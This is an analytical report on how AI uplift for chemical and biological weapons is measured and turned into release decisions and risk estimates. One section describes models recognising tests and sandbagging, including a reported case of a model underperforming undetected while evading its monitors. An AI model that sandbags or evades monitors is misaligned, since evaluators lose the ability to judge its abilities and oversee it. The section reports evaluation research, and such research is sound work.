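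| Success without the model | Success with the model | Power with 100 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 89% | about 80 |
| 5% | 10% | 27% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | below 10% | about 2,300 |

In the middle row, researchers would expect five successes without the model and ten with it. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so nearly three in four such studies would find no significant effect even though the model had doubled the chance of success. Detecting the doubling more reliably would take 860 people, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With participants split evenly between the two groups, a study of that size would have about a 17% chance of detecting the same doubling.

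Low statistical power also inflates the results that reach significance. Suppose the model's true effect is to raise the success rate by five percentage points, and a study tests 100 people with the model and 100 without it. If five people succeed without the model, at least 13 must succeed with it for the difference to be significant. That is a difference of at least eight points, so readers who see only the significant studies would overestimate the effect.

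Researchers can raise statistical power by choosing a task that a moderate number of people can complete without help, but almost everybody may fail at a realistic task. Active Site suggests running larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline before fixing a trial's size, and running longer trials so that more people finish. Several people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend measuring subtasks, as Active Site did.

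### Does the result carry over to real actors and later models?

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study people who resemble them in a few chosen ways. Students are available and affordable, and one interviewee who wanted to study lawyers recruited law students instead because lawyers' time cost too much. Some organisations use their own employees or people with security clearances, who may have more technical skill than the attackers they stand in for.

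Trial results also tend to describe the average participant, while the danger may come from someone unusual. Suppose one person in 100 has the ability and persistence to succeed with a model's help. If 55 people use the model, half the number of participants in the median study, there is a 58% chance that none of them is such a person. The study could then find no successes, even though a country of millions would have many people capable of succeeding.

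Practitioners can't fully correct for the differences between study participants and real attackers. They recommend recording participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI so that readers can judge who the results apply to. Bonuses can give participants some of an attacker's motivation, but not the willingness to break the law or to keep trying for years.

Participants' skill with AI also affects how well results apply outside a study. One interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. In Active Site's trial, participants' total use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to a model, which can be much smaller than the effect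 of using it well. Some of the biology novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, which may be one reason the two studies reached such different results.

Another interviewee thought that people often confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they will do a few years after a model's release, when they have learned to use it. A trial measures current performance, but safety decisions often depend on later performance, and a company that waits for users to become skilled before testing will get its results too late for those decisions.

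Researchers can't easily repeat an uplift study on a new model. Software can rerun a benchmark overnight, but a trial needs new participants because the previous ones have already learned the task. Six months later, those people would probably also be better at using AI, and researchers could mistake that improvement for progress in the models.

One proposal is to study products during staged releases, comparing people who already have access with people who are still waiting. This could work well for office software but is much less promising for weapons, because attempts are rare and researchers would seldom observe who succeeded. Another interviewee suggested using AI agents in place of participants in pilot studies. Agents could expose badly worded tasks cheaply, but they may not make the mistakes that people make. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies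 with different designs, because no single design avoids all these problems.

### How a test can understate ability

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. Instructions, tools and time to reason can change a score considerably, so weak elicitation understates the model's ability.

The format of a test can also hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test and asked for a single correct answer to each question. In SecureBio's format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format may have been close to their ceiling, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have missed a substantial improvement.

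Counting refusals as failures also lowers a score, and would have lowered Claude Opus 4's on SecureBio's pathogen test. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when they tested models on their long virology task, so those scores reflect both the models' ability and their tendency to refuse.

Testing a version with fewer safeguards avoids this, but the extra training that removes refusals may also damage performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of o1, which scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. Testing both versions shows whether removing the safeguards has lowered performance.

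### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model generated statements that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching.

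According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found similar evidence about GPT-6 Astra, with signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and advises readers to consider that absence together with the findings on test awareness.

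A model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to sandbag on tests without the monitors noticing. This result doesn't show that the model sandbags unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company found no sandbagging, but it could have missed it, as the monitors did in OpenAI's test of a different model.

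These findings are about models' general behaviour and don't show whether, or by how much, recognising a test changes scores on questions about weapons. A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge might refuse more often or give worse answers, which would make it look safer than it is. It might instead answer more freely because it treats the situation as harmless, and the test would then overstate what a customer could get. The share of samples with signs of awareness doesn't measure this effect, because a model can recognise a test and still answer as it would have otherwise.

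Human trials may be less prone to the problem, because a novice's long, untidy conversation looks more like ordinary use than an exam question does. This is a plausible but untested guess.

### How a test can overstate ability

A model can score well on a question because it saw the answer in training. Suppose a model could answer 40% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but 30 of them appeared in its training data with their answers. It gets those 30 right and 28 of the other 70, so it scores 58% instead of 40%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists this problem and two others: developers may tune a model to a particular benchmark without improving the underlying ability, and a model may rely on shortcuts in the questions. The review recommends checking that performance doesn't collapse when testers control for such shortcuts.

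Human scores can mislead in the opposite direction. People who are tired, poorly paid or short of time do worse than they could, which makes the model look better. Studies therefore need to elicit people's best performance as well as the model's. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 studies that had collected human scores to compare with those of AI models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. Claims that a model "beats experts" thus depend heavily on how the experts were tested.

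Laboratory trials make some of the work easier than it would be in reality. Because Active Site supplied the materials and kept the tasks separate, the success rates in both groups are probably higher than novices would achieve on their own. It is less clear whether the measured uplift is too high or too low. A trial that skips finding materials and setting up a laboratory misses part of the benefit if models are good at helping with those steps. But if nobody could get past them, even with a model, help with the later steps would make no practical difference.

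### Trials are slower than releases

Even a trial without these faults may finish too late. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Setting up Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. In a February 2026 post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, reports that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Active Site published the results almost six months after the last session.

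The trial cost $1.9 million. By Righetti's figures, the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Developers can reuse benchmarks on each new model, but Righetti replies that much of their value lay in showing that models were worse than experts, and that most benchmarks lost that value within months. Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can organise a trial well.

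Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, and more often over time, alongside benchmarks for each release. The trials would show whether the benchmarks are a good guide to what people can do. For example, if novices gained little from models with a certain benchmark score, a new model with a similar score would be less worrying. A much higher score would fall outside the range the trial had tested. Each trial could include models from several companies, which would cost less than running a separate trial for each but make it harder to tell which model helped. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting participants as new models came out.

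The proposal depends on companies being able to reverse a release. If a trial reveals a problem with a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can strengthen the safeguards. It can't do that with an open-weight model, because people have already downloaded the files and can run them without the company. Righetti adds that the proposal fails if the gap between trials is too long or the harm possible during it is intolerable.

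The condition is hard to meet even for models that companies host themselves, because strengthening safeguards doesn't take back information that users have already received. If four new models kept coming out every eight weeks, about 13 would appear between trials held six months apart. Two trials a year would be a large improvement, but developers would still have to rely on faster tests for most releases.

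### What developers withhold

Readers often can't check for these problems because published reports leave out the necessary details. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study complained that model reports may not make clear whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

Developers withhold information for several reasons. Questions about weapons may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and describing how testers got around safeguards could help an attacker do the same. Published questions may also enter the training data of later models. Some elicitation methods are commercially valuable, so withholding them protects the company rather than the public. When a report omits information without explanation, readers can't tell which reason applies.

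The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which drew on advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the ability, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Which version was tested, with which safeguards and tools |
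| Model performance | Average scores, uncertainty and number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, and how long they had |
| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and no points otherwise. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test perfectly. Such a description is still useful because readers could then see that the test was poor.

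The standard lets developers withhold dangerous details from publication. They can black out parts of a sample question, or give sensitive information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the information. This is a sensible compromise, but readers have to trust the independent body's judgement, and they learn little from a brief confirmation about how closely it examined the information.

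Reed and colleagues used the standard to assess reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to assess, or nothing.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one test in at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly in the Claude 4 report, 11 of the 20 that applied in the o3 report, and five of 19 in the Gemini report.

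The companies often left out different information. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report, at no risk to the public, by adding the figures it left out.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question from a benchmark, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of which results would have changed its conclusion about risk. Security concerns could partly explain the first two omissions. They justify the third less well, because a company can say what score would have worried it without revealing any questions. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the company's conclusion.

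Reed and colleagues assessed the reports against a standard they had helped to write, and the companies had published those reports before the standard existed. The team sent its judgements to the companies and invited objections before finalising them. It also thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the scores may not apply to later reports.

The standard's first version covers benchmarks and has only preliminary advice on uplift trials. It advises researchers to report how they recruited participants, what training participants received, which models and safeguards the trial used, and how they dealt with cheating. It also refers them to CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for medical trials, which Active Site followed in its trial. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts reviewed the risks of publishing that trial and approved its release. The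 report gives the group sizes, hours, software restrictions and protocol changes that outsiders need to judge the result, which shows that researchers can report a trial in detail despite secrecy concerns when the task is a harmless stand-in.

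## How measurements become release decisions and risk estimates

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge from tests, trials and expert opinions whether it would give a malicious actor "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. Few companies attach a number to these words, though Amazon's rule required a gain of at least 10% of the scale. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, says the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

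The decision therefore rests on judgement. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision, which an outsider could not work out from the scores alone.

### Whose ability, what harm, compared with what

Anthropic's policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

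Footnotes make CB-2 more precise. The harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means, for example, a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. CB-1, the threshold that most uplift trials address, has no such footnotes, so the policy defines neither "significantly" nor the baseline for it.

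The two thresholds also require different experiments. For CB-1, researchers can compare novices who have a model with novices who don't. For CB-2, they would naturally compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist. A model could double a skilled team's speed without reaching CB-2, because the team might still need the specialist.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single level for uplift in this field. The table compares the levels that cover people with limited skills or resources, along with CB-2.

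| | Anthropic, CB-1 | Anthropic, CB-2 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical training | A well-resourced team | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Harm | Known weapons, catastrophic damage | Novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
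| Compared with | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023, as an example | Tools available in 2021 | No year given |
| Size of uplift required | "Significantly" | Replaces a rare specialist | "Meaningful" | No number |

Fixing the baseline to a particular year guards against the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds only a little to the one before. In practice, though, researchers cannot give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

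Google DeepMind's wording describes risk more closely than the others do, because expected harm depends on how many people try as well as on how much a model helps each of them. It is also harder to test, since no trial measures how many people would try.

### The same idea in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk covers a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, for example. The definition includes far smaller harms than Anthropic's CB-2 does.

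The law also sets a rough baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This test compares a model's output with other sources, whereas an uplift trial compares people's performance. The two can give different results when a model helps mainly by explaining public facts. Novices might do much better in a trial even though every fact they received was already on the web, and a lawyer could argue that the exclusion applies.

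The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to describing uplift. It describes the CBRN risk as a model significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Companies that sign the code must set their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and the code doesn't quantify "significantly".

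Anthropic uses the same CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds in its compliance framework for both regimes. The law requires the company to have thresholds and follow its published procedures, but the company chose the wording of the thresholds it measures its models against.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

The first judgment to trigger stronger safeguards came in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company could release a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, was already in place.

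Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, which at that time also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not concluded that the threshold was reached, but released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

In one trial, novices wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, some with help from Opus 4 and some without. Anthropic had estimated from modelling that if the scores of people with the model were 5 or more times those of people without it, the added risk would be significant, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean minimal added risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, which is below the lower threshold. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, far too few to tell a true ratio of 2.5 from one of 3, and Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to be reassuring.

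This rule required the company to show that a model was safely below the threshold, so a small or noisy trial led to more caution. If the company had instead needed proof that the model was dangerous, it could have used the same trial to justify doing nothing.

The drawback is that once the safeguards are in place, a firmer answer would change little, so the company has less reason to pay for one. In September 2026, more than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and said it may spend less time on that question when the matching safeguards already exist. When Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it is therefore taking a precaution, and the label does not prove that the model gives novices significant help.

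### From pass or fail to an overall account of risk

Anthropic replaced this system on 24 February 2026. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite that introduced Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

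A Risk Report starts with the threat models and the evidence about what each AI model can do. It then describes the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The thresholds are still used, but mainly to indicate how strong an argument for safety a developer should make.

Anthropic says it made the change because of competition. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe. It therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

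An overall account can include things that a threshold leaves out, such as whether the filters work and who has access, but it is also a much harder test to fail. Under the old rule, readers could ask whether the company had put the required safeguards in place before release, whereas now they have to decide whether a long and sometimes partly redacted argument is convincing.

Outside reviewers could help, but the policy requires a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing CB-2 would not by itself require one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so for the next one.

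Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little because rivals offer the same thing. The company also promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is high, even if its own contribution is small.

### A higher threshold with new wording

The higher threshold has changed several times. In March 2025 it covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. By early 2026 it referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, introduced the current test of whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a record of changes in companies' terms.

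In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without its safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Those statements are compatible under the new wording, because a team can get significant help and still need its specialist. They would have been harder to reconcile under the older threshold, which was about helping expert-backed teams, though it had other conditions too, so Mythos 5 might not have crossed it. The new wording is usefully more precise. But a company that redefines a threshold shortly before a model comes close to it should also report how the model would have done under the old one, so that readers can separate changes in the models from changes in the wording.

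Anthropic's safeguards for Mythos 5 were more cautious than its verdict on the model. It placed a wider set of restrictions on sensitive biology than it had for weaker models, as though Mythos 5 were partway to CB-2.

### Strong scores and a negative verdict

The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows most clearly how little depended on the test scores. For most of its automated tests, Anthropic had set a threshold above which it would call a result notable.

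| Test | Mark for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology design tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Designing and predicting genetic sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | A simple use of a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

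The virology tests relate to CB-1. Models exceeded the expert average on them in 2025, so that average no longer distinguishes new models from one another. On another CB-1 test, on designing DNA, the model met every criterion for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the grades reflect whether a design would work.

The sequence and virus-shell tests relate to CB-2 and use unpublished data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. In the sequence test, the model receives RNA sequences with experimental scores, predicts the scores of others, and designs new sequences meant to score highly. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best human participant at prediction. Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so a high score did not establish CB-2, although a low one would have been evidence against it.

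The negative verdict came from human experts, who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The experts rated most of the scenarios as feasible, so the low ratings concern how much the model added to what they already knew.

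From these sessions Anthropic drew up four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying for CB-2:

- The model rarely produces ideas that reviewers consider new.
- It develops whatever approach the user suggests without questioning it, and is too optimistic about obstacles.
- It sometimes misstates what published papers found.
- It gives precise figures that turn out to be guesses, and writes plans that ignore the user's limits on space and staff.

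These weaknesses are a reasonable basis for the verdict, because a team relying on the model instead of a specialist would have nobody to catch its errors. The evidence for the weaknesses is less secure, because the experts used an earlier version of the model without its refusals, and Anthropic suspects that the faults are somewhat worse in that version. Better prompting and software also reduce the faults, although the shortage of ideas persists. A patient team with good tools might therefore get more from the model than the experts did.

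The exercise on a plant disease seems to be evidence against this, because Anthropic concluded that generalist biologists with the model could largely close the gap with specialists. But those specialists were ordinary PhD-level plant pathologists, while CB-2 concerns people so rare that there may be only hundreds in the world. No exercise has included a team that had one of them.

### Objections from outside

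Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but they objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

Their main complaint was that the verdict depends on subjective ratings from a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three in chemistry. A simple calculation supports them. Even if nine experts rate a model and none gives it a 4, the data are still compatible with up to 28% of such experts giving it a 4. Two of the chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 and the third gave it a 0, so a different choice of chemists could easily have led to different ratings.

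The reviewers also thought that the sequence-design test might have understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens, which cost about $50 at the public price. The reviewers assumed that suitable scientists earn $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources. At those prices, the ratio is actually about six to fifteen. Equal spending isn't obviously the right standard, but attackers would have no reason to limit their spending to $50.

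Anthropic's results give this objection some support. In a second version of the test, Mythos 5.1 had a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. The reports may account for more of the gain than the extra budget does, so publishing scores at several budgets, as the reviewers suggested, would be more informative.

Their remaining objection is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk comparable to those for other risks. It had given outside evaluators access to a near-final model to check risks such as the automation of AI research. For chemical and biological risk, contractors had done useful work running exercises and grading answers, but none had published a judgment on whether the evidence as a whole justified the verdict. This seems the most important of the objections,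 because when a verdict depends on how a company weighs experts' impressions rather than on scores, outsiders can't check it without seeing those impressions.

### Mythos 5.2 and the sudden advance

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that it did not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main findings. Teams worked on one of two research problems for 16 hours. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the work in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

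The model appears to save a lot of time on work that is still far from practical use. Low feasibility mattered more than time saved. This fits the wording of CB-2, because a plan that won't work does not replace a specialist, even if it was written quickly.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict, thinking it unlikely that such a modest improvement had taken the model over the threshold, but objected that Anthropic gathers many numbers and then makes a judgement without having said how high they would need to be to change it. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

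There is good reason to share that doubt, because the case against CB-2 rests on a few recurring faults, such as poor judgement and a lack of new ideas. If those faults hold back an otherwise very capable model, fixing one of them could improve its abilities sharply. The fix might come from a new model or from better software around an existing one. In the second case, no model release would prompt a new round of tests.

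Anthropic partly addresses this problem by applying wider safeguards before a model reaches CB-2. This margin limits the damage from a late discovery, provided that the safeguards hold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows this approach in practice. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

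### Why uplift is not yet risk

A release decision is ultimately about harm, and in the formula that Anterola and colleagues published, a trial bears mainly on the chance that an attempt succeeds. Splitting that chance into parts shows where a trial result enters. In a simple version,

added successes per year = N × a × g × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of people who try in a year, a is the share who obtain the materials and equipment, and g is the share of those who get the model's help despite its safeguards. The last term is how much the model changes their chance of success.

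Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people try each year, 10% get the materials, 10% of those get past the model's safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years. Without safeguards it would add 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. The model raises the chance of success by the same 2 percentage points in both cases, so a trial that measured only that increase, even perfectly, could not distinguish between them.

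The terms can also influence one another. A model that helps people find equipment raises a, and one that makes success look achievable may raise N. Defences outside the model also affect the risk, since checks on orders of sensitive materials lower a, and early outbreak detection and vaccine stocks reduce the harm from each success.

Published risk assessments follow the same order but mostly use words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out its cases from threat model to capabilities, safeguards and overall risk. By September the company was describing the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with its safeguards in place, as low "but still not negligible". A reader can't tell whether that means one chance in a thousand or one in a million, so readers who accept the description may still disagree about the size of the risk.

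Much depends on g, because a verdict of low risk for a model with CB-1 capabilities is mostly a claim about safeguards, and safeguards can fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats. Contractors may be unlikely attackers, but any risk estimate from that period that assumed the filters covered everyone was wrong, and no uplift trial could have revealed the error.

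Safeguards also change between trials. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar sensitive work in fields such as virology. If nearly all the removed blocks had been stopping harmless questions, g hardly changed, but we can't tell from the 85% figure alone whether they had.

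### Forecasts with conditions attached

Nobody can measure N or count successes that have not happened, so some researchers ask forecasters for estimates. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimates came from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate per year |
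|---|---|
| No further condition | 0.3% |
| AI models match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If the annual probability of such an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, we would expect one about every 67 years instead of every 330. Since each would kill at least 100,000 people, the expected toll would rise from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500. The experts also thought that two kinds of defence could remove most of the added risk, as the last row shows.

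Most of the experts did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute's follow-up found that o3 had probably matched them by April 2025, before the estimates were published. Later models have performed much better.

The experts gave the 1.5% figure when they thought such a score was years away, and they may have pictured a world in which models were also far more useful in laboratories, so it can't be taken as the current yearly risk. When the score arrived early, either the risk had grown fivefold or the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed. The later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues supports the second explanation. Its respondents' median estimate for 2028 never rose above 0.3%, even though models had already far exceeded the expert average on the virology test. This comparison is rough because the two panels were different.

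The safeguards in the last row have been adopted unevenly. Several developers now filter dangerous biology requests, but one company's filter does not cover open-weight models. In September 2026, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), an article by a physician, still listed DNA order screening among the gaps in US defences.

Other surveys are harder to use in risk estimates, although their results are easier to report. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. This shows that most of them agreed on the direction of the change, but not how large they thought it was. Someone who believed the risk had gone from 0.3% to 0.4% and someone who believed it had gone from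 0.3% to 5% could both have answered yes.

### Five cases from real use

Records of how people use a model are another possible source of evidence, since they involve real people with real aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered misuse that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It included five biology cases, but none involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

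The users in all five cases were scientists or research groups. Two cases involved research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, one involved altering viruses to avoid immune defences, and two involved toxins. Some users had disguised their location or identity to reach a service that Anthropic does not offer in their countries.

Bettelheim and Owens report that the company took the cases as a sign that states of concern have links to sensitive research, and that the people involved routinely evade its access controls. It did not see them as evidence that Claude was bringing a biological attack closer.

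Even that may overstate what the records show. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that no one can determine from the records what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Scientists in blocked countries may evade controls simply to get the tools that their colleagues elsewhere use, although evasion can also be a sign of secrecy. Military institutes also study infectious diseases to protect their own troops.

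In the same report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it, and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. For cyberattacks, it can at least count victims and stolen records. Besides intent, the biology cases were missing an outcome to count and a comparable group working without Claude. A scientist who got a fluent grant application from Claude might have written an equally good one alone a week later.

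The number of cases is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples from the activity its systems detected. The company found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, in a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Nobody can estimate N from either figure without knowing how many cases the company missed.

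Usage records provide some information that trials can't. They show that trained scientists, not only the novices who take part in most studies, bring sensitive work to these models, which makes the shortage of trials with experts more serious. They also show what people do after a refusal. When Claude refused a request from one of the groups, the group took it to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has not disclosed whether that model answered.
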